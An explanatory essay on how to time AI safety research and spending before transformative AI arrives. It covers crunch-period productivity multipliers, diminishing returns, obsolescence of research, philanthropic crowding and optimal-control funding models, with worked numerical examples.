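# Late crunch periods and AI-assisted productivity in models of when to do AI safety research

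## The scheduling problem and the crunch period

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems under control and make them behave as people intend. Few people do it and the money for it is limited, so whoever directs that effort must decide how much to spend now, on today's systems, and how much to keep for the years just before transformative AI arrives. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. Models of this decision are used to work out how a planner should spread safety work over the time before transformative AI arrives, when the arrival date is uncertain and the planner cannot change it.

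Some safety researchers claim that most of the safety work that counts will happen shortly before companies deploy dangerous AI. One forum post estimates that 90 percent of it will happen after the first model capable of catastrophe is trained and before its developer starts using it internally. Until that model exists, researchers can only experiment on weak stand-ins for it. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports a blunter version of the claim, that most present work is marginal. The essay suggests that people who say this may have run out of ideas for what to do now, but grants that their reasoning has some logic.

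Even if the 90 percent figure is right, it doesn't by itself justify holding effort back, because the share of work done late depends on how much effort people put in late as well as on how much each hour achieves. If the field puts nine times as much effort into the final stretch as into all the years before, 90 percent of the work will be done late even if a late hour achieves the same as an hour today. The forum post recommends working now, on the grounds that researchers' hours will be so scarce at the end that months of preparation are worthwhile if they save days then. A scheduling decision should compare what one unit of effort achieves now with what the same unit would achieve later, allowing for the chance that it comes too late.

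### The basic model

The planner starts with a budget M of money, labour or compute and spends it at a rate x(t). Spending builds a stock of safety knowledge, R(t), meaning the accumulated useful research that raises the chance that transformative AI goes well. AI arrives at an unknown date, with probability density p(t), and whatever stock exists on that date is put to the test. In symbols:

dM/dt = −x(t)

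dR/dt = x(t)^η

U = ∫ p(t) · Q(R(t)) dt

Q is the probability of success given the stock, and the planner chooses the spending path that maximizes U, the overall probability of success. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) reduce their larger model to this form, with interest on unspent money added. They make Q an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−l(R − R₀))), where R₀ is the stock at which the probability of success is 50% and l sets how steeply the probability rises around R₀.

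One of the two parameters that matter most is the returns exponent η, which measures how output responds to the rate of effort. At η = 1, doubling the rate doubles the output. Cook and Corlouer take η = 0.3 for research, so doubling the rate raises output by a factor of only 2^0.3, or 1.23. A planner who saves ten years of budget and spends it all in one year gets about twice a normal year's output, since 10^0.3 is 2.0. Spending the same budget evenly over ten years would have produced ten times a normal year's output. The value 0.3 is a guess. Cook reports having thought about each parameter for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more", and his 90 percent interval runs from 0.1 to 0.6.

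The arrival hazard, h, is the chance per year that transformative AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If h is constant, the probability that it has not arrived after t years is e^(−ht). At a hazard of 0.1, that probability is 90 percent after one year and 61 percent after five. Real forecasts seldom have a constant hazard. Ord's median date is 2038, twelve years after he wrote, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 years to 100. These dates imply an average hazard of about 3.5 percent a year for the first three years, about 6.5 percent a year from then until 2038, and under 2 percent a year from 2038 to 2126.

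### Constant productivity

Suppose first that an hour of safety work is equally productive in every year, including the years just before AI arrives. A planner has 100 units of effort to divide between today and a date five years from now, and the hazard is 0.1 per year. There is then a 39 percent chance that AI arrives before the second date, in which case any effort saved for that date does nothing. The table gives the expected stock of knowledge when AI arrives for several ways of dividing the effort, scaled so that spending it all today scores 100.

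| Spent today / in five years | η = 1 | η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 67 / 33 | 87 | 132 |
| 50 / 50 | 80 | 130 |
| 0 / 100 | 61 | 61 |

Without diminishing returns (η = 1), every unit moved to the later date loses 39 percent of its expected value, so the planner should spend everything today. With η = 0.3, the first few units spent at either date achieve far more than the last few. The best plan is then to spend about two thirds of the budget today and a third in five years, which beats spending everything today by 32 percent. Diminishing returns therefore justify saving some of the budget for later even if productivity does not rise. Spending nothing today is the worst choice in both columns.

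The table measures knowledge, but the planner wants success. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it. One more unit of work then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done on the problem by the time someone needs the answer. If AI comes early, x is small and each unit adds more. So a planner should give early arrival more weight than its probability alone suggests.

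Cotton-Barratt quantified this using estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By their median estimates, AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within twenty years as in the following five decades, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem as to the later one, and the later problem would have ten times the total resources. Multiplying these ratios makes a unit of work aimed at early AI about three times as valuable as one aimed at later AI. In a second model, where work done today attracts more work in proportion, the later problem was instead worth about 1.5 times as much as the early one. The probability estimates are out of date. Anyone who now shares Ord's median must think AI is more likely than not to arrive within twenty years, which raises the 0.22 ratio above one and strengthens the case for early work.

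An S-shaped Q can work against this. On the flat bottom of the curve, a little more knowledge barely changes the odds, so a planner with a small budget may do better to save until it can raise its stock of knowledge up the steep part.

The analysis so far treats danger as a single test on a single day. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) instead models danger as accruing over a takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts. Safety knowledge lowers the hazard of every later model, so knowledge acquired earlier makes more models safer. Gan finds that a laboratory that diverts compute from customers to safety research should divert more early on, relative to what customers keep, unless the productivity of safety research rises fast.

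### The late multiplier

The crunch-time claim concerns that exception. The crunch period is the last stretch before the arrival date, when a unit of safety effort may achieve more than before. The late multiplier, k, is the ratio of the safety knowledge a unit of effort yields in the crunch period to what it yields now. The comparison holds the rate of effort fixed because η already covers the loss that occurs if everyone spends their savings in the same few months and gets in each other's way. Including that loss in k would count it twice.

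People give three reasons to expect k to exceed one.

- Better information: researchers near the end can see which systems and which dangers they face, and Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, had already argued in 2014 that this makes a unit of direct work worth more the later it comes.
- Urgency: people may work harder, and laboratories and governments may act on safety findings that they would now set aside.
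- AI assistants: capable systems may take over much of the coding, the experiments and in time the reasoning, so that an hour of human direction produces more research.

A high k does not remove the time pressure of the crunch period. Byrnes (2023), in *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, accepts that late researchers will know more about how the dangerous systems work, but argues that this does not justify moving resources late. Those researchers will be short of time because someone less careful may deploy first. Conceptual research can take years, and so can persuading a field to accept a counterintuitive result or building and debugging a complex set of tools. Hiring ten times as many people does not make any of this work ten times faster.

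The model can represent part of this objection as a low η, which means that effort squeezed into a short period yields little extra. It leaves out another part because its equations let knowledge accumulate in any order and at any speed. If one piece of research must be complete before the next can start, researchers cannot use the crunch period at all without early work, and a single number k cannot represent this dependence.

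### Three ways to say when "late" is

A modeller who wants productivity to rise near the end has to decide whether the rise depends on the calendar date, the time left before arrival, or how capable AI has become. If everything goes to schedule, the choice makes no difference because all three move together. Under uncertainty they can diverge, and each choice then puts the planner at risk of a different mistake.

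**The calendar date.** Productivity here is a function k(t) of the year. It rises as training programmes mature, software improves and the field grows, whether or not transformative AI is near. Cook and Corlouer suggest a similar approach as one way to represent AI tools, by letting research become cheaper over time. Suppose effort becomes three times as productive five years from now, and the hazard is again 0.1. In 39 percent of cases AI arrives before then, and whatever the planner saved is lost. In the other 61 percent each saved unit yields three. Each saved unit therefore yields 1.8 on average, but the planner is least prepared when AI comes early, which on Cotton-Barratt's reasoning is when one more unit of work would have done the most.

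**The time left before arrival.** Here productivity depends on T − t, where T is the arrival date and t is the current date. Ord's point about information has this form, because researchers can aim their work better when the threat is closer. An alternative that Cook and Corlouer offer for AI tools also has this form, since research yields more after a "fire alarm", a signal that AI is near. Every world then has a crunch period with higher productivity, however soon AI comes, and the planner's problem is to recognise it.

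A planner who can't recognise the crunch period may gain nothing by waiting for it. Suppose effort is three times as productive in the last two years before AI arrives, the hazard is still 0.1 per year, and the planner gets no signal of when AI will arrive. In any given year before arrival, the chance that the last two years have already begun is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent. The expected yield of a unit of effort is therefore 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 3 = 1.36 in every year until AI arrives. A planner who waits gains nothing in expected productivity and still risks being too late, as under constant productivity.

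A hazard that rises over time only slightly strengthens the case for waiting. Under the hazards implied by Ord's forecast, the expected yield rises from about 1.14 today to about 1.24 in three years, but the 10 percent chance that AI arrives before then cancels the gain. A multiplier of this kind is a reason to hold effort back only if there is a usable warning.

The crunch period may begin without clear warning. Ord thinks the uncertainty about dates is very unlikely to resolve "until the events are upon us". Byrnes raises the possibility that the endgame has already begun, if getting from present systems to dangerous ones requires no important new insight. There may also be no clear threshold to watch for. The forum post's definition assumes that a company trains a dangerous model and then decides whether to deploy it, but a developer might reach the same point by swapping components in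 and out of a larger system, and not notice until well afterwards.

Productivity can depend on the capability of the available AI, regardless of when that capability arrives. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a safety yield σ(F), the safety knowledge that a fixed share of compute produces per month when capability is F. Its analysis of when to pause explicitly excludes learning that improves with calendar time, so if development stops, F stops changing and the yield stays constant.

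Slowing AI down delays better research tools along with the danger. If a policy postpones AI's arrival by two years and research productivity depends on the calendar date, the extra years come at the end, when work is most productive. If productivity depends on the time left before arrival, the crunch period moves back too, and the extra years are ordinary ones. If it depends on AI capability, the value of the extra years depends on when the slowdown happens. Two years added before good AI research assistants exist have today's productivity, while two years added afterwards are more productive, but more dangerous systems are already running.

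This is why some people want to move quickly at first and slow down later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the real system to study. Safety progress would be very fast for some weeks or months, then fast for about a year with help from advanced AI, then return to roughly its earlier pace, and finally become very slow. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to build the system sooner than would happen by default, then pause before full deployment. But his planner counts the life-years of people now alive, some of whom would die of ordinary causes during each year of waiting, and this is part of the reason for the hurry.

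Byrnes argues against hastening the crunch period solely for the sake of safety research. He says that bringing it forward by N years is like having every safety researcher hibernate for N years and then start work, which is worse than having them work through both those years and the crunch period. This argument is sound if the crunch period has the same length and quality whenever it begins. Some advocates of speed dispute that condition, arguing that an earlier start would leave less unused computing power and so make progress during the crunch period slower. Byrnes doubts this because he thinks existing hardware would already be enough for fast progress once someone knew how to build such an AI system.

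## Better information near the deadline

The late multiplier can exceed one even if nobody works harder or has better tools. Ord's 2014 Global Priorities Project essay on the timing of labour likens people who plan far ahead to people who are nearsighted. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help. People who work nearer the time can fit their work to the danger more exactly.

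Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may discover afterwards that another risk was more pressing, that her part of the AI problem mattered little, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Ord thinks she exposed herself to bad luck that a later start would have spared her, though he doesn't blame her for failing to foresee it. Tools built in the meantime might also have made her work easier. He finds it "quite plausible" that for these reasons specific research now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research later, which corresponds to a late multiplier above 10.

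He gives no calculation for the tenth, but moderately pessimistic assumptions produce it. Suppose a project has a 46 percent chance of meeting each of three conditions: it addresses the right risk, it uses a suitable method, and nobody else would have done it. If these chances are independent, the project meets all three conditions just under 10 percent of the time. The multiplier is then about 10 only if late projects always meet all three. If late projects have an 80 percent chance of meeting each condition, they meet all three 51 percent of the time, and the multiplier is about 5.

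Duplication is the weakest part of the argument. If other people would have solved a problem by 2035, solving it now is redundant only if AI arrives after 2035, because until then the early solution is the only one. Better tools, another part of the argument, also appear in the case for AI assistants, so a modeller who multiplies Ord's factor of ten by a separate speed-up from AI counts some of the same gain twice.

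### Work that belongs early

Ord sets four considerations against nearsightedness. One is course setting, work that changes the direction of the whole effort. It should come soon because it benefits all the years that follow. Another is self-improvement, which should also come soon. Ord uses the term for anything that lastingly raises the capacity of a person or an organisation and needs little upkeep, such as a degree, better management, or political influence.

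Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thinks an hour of early movement building could well bring in a hundred hours later. Such growth levels off once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

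Ord is least certain about serial depth. Some research must be done in stages, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, and a late start forces people to work in parallel at diminishing returns. Ord accepts this as a reason not to save research labour for the last possible year. He doesn't know how long a head start it justifies, but the examples he knows from business suggest a couple of years at most. Byrnes's examples of research that can't be sped up by hiring more people suggest a longer head start.

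Ord concludes that the field should spend more of the coming decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks to later decades. Nearsightedness does little to reduce the value of building up money, influence and committed people early, because they can be directed to whatever the last steps turn out to require. He thinks work that produces growth or a better direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. He makes exceptions for early specialist research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns the subject academic respect, or keeps donors and recruits interested, because this research also helps with direction and growth.

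Ord based that schedule on the assumption that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He took the figure from a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, close to the survey's 2040, but twelve years have passed since 2014. On the 2014 schedule, the decade for growth is over and it is time for specialist work.

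In his 2026 essay, Ord still has doubts about approaches tailored to the details of today's world, noting that large language models did not exist nine years earlier. He also thinks people who work on AI risk underrate projects that take five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field. But he now credits direct work with an advantage he left out in 2014. Safety is more neglected today than it will be later, so each unit of work counts for more. He says this sometimes matters more than the chance that AI arrives before the work pays off.

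### Early and late problems compared

How much neglect matters depends on how fast the value of extra work falls as the total grows. Cotton-Barratt's rule that it falls as 1/x comes from an earlier essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. The essay treats a problem as having a fixed difficulty D, so that people solve it when their total resources reach D and not before. Nobody knows D even to the nearest power of ten. A simple way to express this ignorance is to spread belief evenly over the logarithm of D, between a lowest plausible value a and a highest plausible value b. The chance that x units of work are enough is then the share of that range below x:

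P(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

The extra chance from one more unit is the derivative:

dP/dx = 1 / (x · ln(b/a))

Suppose a is 100 researcher-years and b is a million. Every doubling of the total then adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. An extra researcher-year adds about 0.011 points when the total is 1,000 and a tenth of that when the total is 10,000.

The rule fails when part of the work has a known size. If safety requires 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing on top of whatever is unknown, the first 999 cannot bring success, so the planner is on the flat bottom of an S-shaped curve. The rule also fails if the problem may have no solution, but a fixed chance of impossibility lowers the value of every unit of work in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the comparison between dates.

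To apply the rule to Cotton-Barratt's comparison of early and late AI, let S be the problem of AI that arrives within twenty years and L the problem of AI that arrives in the five decades after that. In his first model, the value of a unit of present work on S relative to a unit on L is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, and r is the total work that everyone will have put into it by the time the answer has to be ready. The resource ratio is inverted because marginal value is proportional to 1/r. The term n measures nearsightedness, the relevance of present work compared with work done when AI has nearly arrived. It is the reciprocal of the late multiplier that better information produces. His median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 multiply to 3.3. The 1.5 means that the information advantage of waiting is 1.5 times as large for the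 later problem as for the early one.

In the second model, where work attracts more work, someone who raises the total ever done on a problem by 1 percent keeps it 1 percent higher at every later date. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, that 1 percent is worth the same whenever AI comes, so r and n drop out. What remains is how large a percentage one unit represents, and that depends on h, the work people have already done:

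v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The median for the historical ratio was 3, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which gives the later problem its 1.5-fold lead. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them.

Both results rest on a small number of guesses by colleagues at one institute. Eight people estimated the probability ratio after discussing it, and five estimated each of the other two ratios without discussion. The table shows how much the first model's answer changes when one ratio varies across the individual estimates and the other two stay at their medians.

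| Ratio | Median | Individual estimates | Value of early relative to later problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 2.6 to 26 |
| Nearsightedness, n(S)/n(L) | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.1 to 6.6 |
| Total resources, r(L)/r(S) | 10 | 1.4 to 30 | 0.46 to 9.9 |

Only the resource ratio can reverse the ranking by itself. One estimator thought present work was more relevant to the later problem than to the early one, but even with that estimate early AI stays slightly ahead. The answer is 0.12 with every ratio at its lowest value and 153 with every ratio at its highest, though no one person necessarily held all the extreme views. In the second model, the estimates of historical work range from 1 to 10 and move the answer from 0.22 to 2.2. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither problem beats the other by several orders of magnitude. He also took the models as weak support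 for putting more work into early AI, and thought better estimates of the ratios were worth getting.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, makes the same comparison for worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It finds that effort to reduce the risk of an AI takeover probably achieves the most if automation is two to ten years away. People who can do direct work now have the most influence at the short end of that range, while funders have the most at the long end, because it takes years to build organisations and train researchers who can use large sums well. A longer wait also brings better strategic understanding, as Ord said, but Forethought warns that postponing work for the longer scenarios sometimes has drawbacks.

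### Retention as a late multiplier

Cotton-Barratt's n puts a number on how well present work will fit the final problem. That number can go straight into the basic model. On the arrival date, the only knowledge that helps is knowledge that applies to the systems that have actually arrived. Let ρ be the retention, the fraction of today's safety knowledge that will still apply then, and let s be the speed of late research relative to research now. A unit of effort today leaves ρ units of usable knowledge. A unit in the crunch period leaves s units, if none of it has time to go out of date. The late multiplier is therefore

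k = s / ρ

If a quarter of today's work will still apply at the end and researchers are no faster then than now, k is 1/0.25, or 4. If they are twice as fast, k is 8. Gan's takeoff model multiplies the same two factors, defining late work's advantage as "the productivity gain times the retention gain". Anyone who asks researchers how much more an hour near the end would be worth should check whether their answers already include obsolescence. If they do, a model that also depreciates early knowledge counts the loss twice.

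Even if a quarter of newer work remains useful on average, its benefit depends on how uncertain that share is. Suppose the field has 25 units of knowledge that will certainly apply and 100 units of newer work. If a quarter of the newer work is sure to apply, the usable stock rises to 50. Suppose instead that all the newer work depends on one assumption about how the final systems will operate, and that the assumption has a 25 percent chance of being right. The usable stock is then 125 with probability one quarter and 25 otherwise. The average is 50 in both cases, but if success depends on the logarithm of the stock, the newer work adds only 58 percent as much to the chance of success in the second case. A planner can avoid part of this loss without waiting, by spreading early work over several guesses about the final systems.

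### Loss by the year or by the advance

Retention and the late multiplier k derived from it also depend on when AI arrives. The simplest assumption is that work loses a fixed percentage of its value each year. If obsolescence accounts for all of Ord's factor of one tenth over the roughly thirty years he had in mind, the loss is about 7.4 percent a year. At that rate, work done today would retain 40 percent of its value after twelve years, his current median for AI's arrival, and k would be 2.5 instead of 10. At Cook and Corlouer's best guess of 3 percent a year, k would be 1.4.

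Knowledge loses value mostly because something new replaces it or the systems it describes disappear, not merely because years pass, though people can also forget or mislay it. Caballero and Jaffe (1993), in *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders*, tested this on patents. They took a random 1 percent of the US patents granted from 1975 to 1992, 12,592 patents, and traced more than 80,000 citations to earlier patents as far back as 1900. A model in which old ideas lose relevance with each new idea fitted the citations much better than one in which they lose it with each year, reducing the sum of squared errors by about 30 percent. The annual loss averaged about 7 percent, but it rose from about 3 percent at the start of the twentieth century to between 10 and 12 percent in 1990. Citations measure how useful an idea is to later inventors, not whether a safety method still works on a new system,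 but these results do show that a constant annual rate can describe even ordinary technology poorly.

Whether safety work loses value with each AI advance or with each year matters most when the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain. If two large advances separate today's AI from transformative AI, and each halves the value of existing safety work, that work keeps a quarter of its value whatever the arrival date. A fixed annual loss of 10.9 percent leaves the same share only if transformative AI arrives in twelve years.

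| AI arrives in | Retention, k with fixed annual loss | Retention, k with loss per advance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 71%, 1.4 | 25%, 4 |
| 12 years | 25%, 4 | 25%, 4 |
| 24 years | 6%, 16 | 25%, 4 |

If safety work loses value at a fixed annual rate, today's work keeps the most value if AI comes early. Little other work will exist in that case, so each unit is also worth the most, and the average retention understates the case for working now. If work instead loses value with each advance in AI, early arrival doesn't preserve more of it, because the final systems will differ from today's as much as they would after a longer wait.

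The timing of the advances matters too. If the second advance comes in the last six months before arrival, work done a year before arrival still loses half its value. Effort held back until a year before arrival is therefore worth twice as much as effort spent today, and only effort spent after the second advance is worth four times as much. A pause in AI development stops the loss per advance, but a fixed annual loss continues through it.

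The patent evidence favours the view that research loses value as the field progresses, but the number of advances still to come is uncertain and probably smaller if AI arrives soon. Forethought expects that on short timelines, superintelligent AI is especially likely to be built with current methods. To that extent, research retains more of its value if AI arrives early, much as the fixed annual rule implies.

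### Information that waiting does not bring

A planner who delays effort to wait for better information assumes that the information will arrive whether or not the work is under way. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, analysed when this assumption holds for firms deciding whether to start large projects such as nuclear power plants. Labour prices, material prices and regulation change whether or not the firm builds, so waiting has value when the uncertainty is about these. Pindyck calls uncertainty about how hard the project is "technical uncertainty". Only doing the project resolves it, so waiting has no value.

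He gives a small example of each. In one, a project is worth $3.20 when complete. It costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, with equal chances. Building now gains $0.20. Waiting, and building only if the cost falls, gains an average of 0.5 × (3.20 − 2), or $0.60. In the other, the first phase costs $1 and has an even chance of completing the project. If it doesn't, a second phase will cost $4 more. Starting is worthwhile even though the finished project is worth $2.80 and its expected cost is $3, because the firm can stop after the first phase. That makes starting worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.80, or $0.40. If the firm waits, it earns nothing and doesn't learn whether the project needs a second phase.

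What Ord calls nearsightedness includes both uncertainty that resolves as events unfold and uncertainty that resolves only through research. As the deadline approaches, people can learn more about which company will lead, how the final systems will work and which problems others will solve, and they can learn this equally well whether or not they have done safety research. They can find out whether a particular method detects a deceptive model, or how much effort a safety proof would take, only after someone has tried.

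Suppose there are four approaches to a safety problem, only one of them works, and a planner has 100 units of effort. Spreading the effort evenly today would put 25 units into the right approach. If events later reveal which approach works, a planner who waits can put all 100 units into it, so the late multiplier k is 4. If only a trial can reveal it, a planner who saves everything learns nothing by waiting, and k is 1. But a planner who spends one unit testing each approach now can later put the remaining 96 units into the one that works. Without the tests, only 24 of those 96 units would have gone there, so the four early units add 72 units of useful work, or 18 each.

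Ord's exception for early research that shows which parts of a risk matter already allows for such tests. If a model instead treats k as a fixed number, full deferral can come out as the best choice because of a multiplier that exists only if somebody does the early work. A single funder may be able to wait while others run the tests, but the field as a whole cannot. Late researchers could run the tests themselves, but this would use up part of the crunch period, and a test that takes as long as the whole period would finish too late to guide any work.

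## Warning, urgency and money held back for the final months

Urgency near the deadline may bring more people and money into safety research, and it may also make each person or dollar achieve more. Only the second effect is a late multiplier. The first makes effort plentiful in the crunch period, so anything a planner has held back adds less.

Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, expected employees of the AI company Anthropic to have a great deal of money to give away before long. In his simple example, other people give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor with $200,000 can either split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. The second $100,000 would raise this year's funding by 9 percent or next year's by 1 percent, so Kaufman favours giving it now.

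In the basic model, the returns exponent η represents this crowding. Let x₀ be the total rate of effort now and x₁ the total rate in the crunch period. The yield of one more unit late, relative to one more unit now, is

late yield / early yield = k · (x₁/x₀)^(η−1)

If η = 0.3 and urgency makes each late unit three times as productive while bringing in ten times as much effort, research output per year rises sixfold (3 × 10^0.3). But an extra unit saved for that period yields only 0.6 times what it yields today (3 × 10^−0.7). The productivity multiplier would have to reach 5 for saving to break even, and higher still if we allow for the chance that AI arrives first.

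Urgency may not raise the productivity of each unit. Cook and Corlouer list reasons on both sides. Urgency spurs harder work and more interest in safety, and it lets funders take risks that would have damaged their reputations earlier. But panic wastes effort, the most useful technical work may be possible only inside secure facilities, laboratories may shut out outsiders for fear of bad actors, and money may motivate people less if they think the world is about to change. Cook guessed that the bad effects would outweigh the good ones.

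*Slowing AI*, a short essay on crunch time, is more optimistic. It notes that a laboratory can pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a critical system safe, only once it has the system. But it also expects the field to be more crowded by then, and concludes only that crunch time is broadly more valuable than the time before it, though it is unclear by how much. Many of the differences it lists between the two periods depend on whether people realise they are in crunch time.

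### The money on its way

By 2026 the crowding is real. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a forum post from that year, estimates that philanthropists will give AI safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion in 2026, that this giving has been growing 1.6-fold a year, and that over $100 billion in present value will eventually be available. It also estimates that an extra billion dollars spent now would lower the chance of an AI takeover by the equivalent of 0.15 percentage points. The same billion, invested and then spent on computing power during an intelligence explosion (a burst of very fast AI progress), would lower it by about 0.04 points, or perhaps 0.1 with better investments, though the post calls its estimates for late spending very unstable. The post still favors spending most of the field's money late, because funding the nonprofits until superintelligence costs only about $7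 billion and the rest has no early use of that kind.

The field may not be able to use all of the new money. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) counts AI safety more narrowly. In its main scenario, the money available for the field in 2028 is 31 times what the field received in 2025, but the field can responsibly spend only 4.2 times the 2025 amount. About $20 billion accumulates unspent between 2028 and 2032, and the field can absorb a full year's funding only from 2033. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast. If it is roughly right, the crowding formula with a 4.2-fold rise in spending gives a break-even multiplier of 2.7, compared with 11 if the field spent everything. The lower multiplier makes saving look better, but a planner's savings would have to wait behind the $20 billion already unspent.

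In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Davidson argue for waiting. They think a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly multiply an investment 10 to 100 times. They also argue that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, when AI workers would remove the hiring bottleneck, and that donors shouldn't aim to spend everything before human-level AI arrives. One objection they list is that new money could crowd out old, and they think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

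In a draft, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5 percent of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from the charitable funding platform Manifund, suggests 30 to 50 percent. Its main argument is that future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies, so their money will grow as fast as anyone else's. For example, one donor's $1 billion might be half of all giving this year. If the donor waits until it has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others have waiting will have grown to $1 trillion, and the donor's share will be 1 percent.

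Waiting cuts the money's value by a factor of 50 if value is measured by share of funding. This overstates the loss if early and late research add to the same stock of knowledge, because a large amount of late research then makes early research matter less too. In the basic model with η = 0.3, a 500-fold rise in annual spending cuts the yield of the last dollar by a factor of 77. A tenfold investment return reduces that loss to a factor of about 8, so late money would still need a multiplier of about 8 to break even, which is a lot to expect from urgency alone.

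### A model with money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer's full model was an attempt to work out such a schedule for a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. The funder splits spending between research (x) and influence over AI developers (z), and whatever remains earns a return r. Three equations describe the stocks of money M, research R and influence I:

dM/dt = r·M − x − z

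dR/dt = x^η · R^α − 0.03·R

dI/dt = c(t) · z^θ · I^β − 0.25·I

Here η is 0.3, as in the basic model, and θ is 0.2, so spending on influence has even steeper diminishing returns. Influence also fades much faster than research, losing half its value in 2.8 years, because the developers a funder influences may fall behind others. The term c(t) represents competition. By Cook's guess, a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2 percent as much. The exponents α and β describe whether a large stock makes it easier to produce more. Cook set α to zero because he was unsure of the net effect, and β to 0.3 because he thought people who already have influence find it easier to gain more.

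The funder's preparedness, S, is a weighted combination of the two stocks, in which research can only partly make up for a lack of influence. S is now the input to the basic model's S-shaped curve. The funder still maximizes U, but the full model discounts the future by 2 percent a year to allow for other catastrophes and anything else that might make the work useless.

Optimal control, the method used to solve the model, values each stock at each moment by how much one more unit would raise U. On the best path, the last dollar spent on research, the last spent on influence and the last saved are all worth the same. If a dollar of research is worth more than a dollar in the bank, the funder should spend faster until diminishing returns make the two equal. A computer has to search for the best path numerically and doesn't always find it.

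The table gives the approximate share of its money that the funder should have spent each year, on average, from 2022 to 2030. An easy problem is one that would have had a 25 percent chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022. The chance is 10 percent for a medium problem and 4 percent for a hard one.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
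| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

At the time, funders were spending at most 3 percent a year. With a median arrival of 2030, the best schedule beat spending a constant 4 percent a year by 12 to 39 percent, depending on difficulty. The hard row has the widest range because saving up for the steep part of the S-shaped curve helps only if there is time.

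These rates are now out of date. Cook and Corlouer estimated that $4 billion was available for AI risk, about 15 percent of a total that included Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune. His company FTX collapsed weeks after they published. They also based their initial growth rate of 20 percent a year on that total. They had tested slower growth, down to 5 percent, and found that it lowered the best spending rate but left it above what funders were actually spending.

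A second model in the same report separates capacity that grows, such as skills, people and trust, from direct work that soon goes out of date, such as applying safety ideas to current systems. The planner uses up capacity to do direct work. With a median arrival of 2040 or 2050, the planner should convert at most about 3 percent of capacity a year in the near term, and with a median of 2030, between 5 and 10 percent. The heaviest conversion starts only after the most likely arrival date, because capacity grows faster than the probability of arrival falls. This is an odd plan for anyone who takes that date seriously, and it depends partly on the forecast putting almost no probability on the first few years. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that a forecast with more weight there would mean converting more capacity at the start.

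### The warning stage

All the rates in the table assume that AI arrives without notice. The model also has an optional warning stage, in which the fire alarm tells the funder that AI is exactly T years away. The funder can then spend a fraction f of the remaining money, at a constant rate y = f·M/T, divided between research and influence. Nothing depreciates in this stage, and both exponents can take new values, η′ and α′. If y now stands for the part of the rate that goes to research, research grows at y^η′ · R^α′. Solving that equation gives the stock on the arrival date:

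R_final = [R^(1−α′) + (1−α′) · T · y^η′]^(1/(1−α′))

Cook set T at half a year, with a 90 percent interval from one month to two years. He based this on how far a less careful laboratory would be behind a leader that had built human-level AI and was holding it back for safety reasons. He set f at 10 percent, with an interval from 1 to 50 percent, because funders may doubt the alarm, may be unable to sell their assets in time, and can make payments only at a limited rate. The returns exponent for research fell from 0.3 to 0.05, and the exponent for influence fell from 0.2 to 0.1. At an exponent of 0.05, ten times as much money produces only 12 percent more research.

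A six-month warning with 10 percent of the money available to spend raised utility, the discounted chance of success, by 36 percent compared with no warning. A one-year warning with 20 percent available raised it by 56 percent. For comparison, increasing the budget by 50 percent raised utility by 22 percent.

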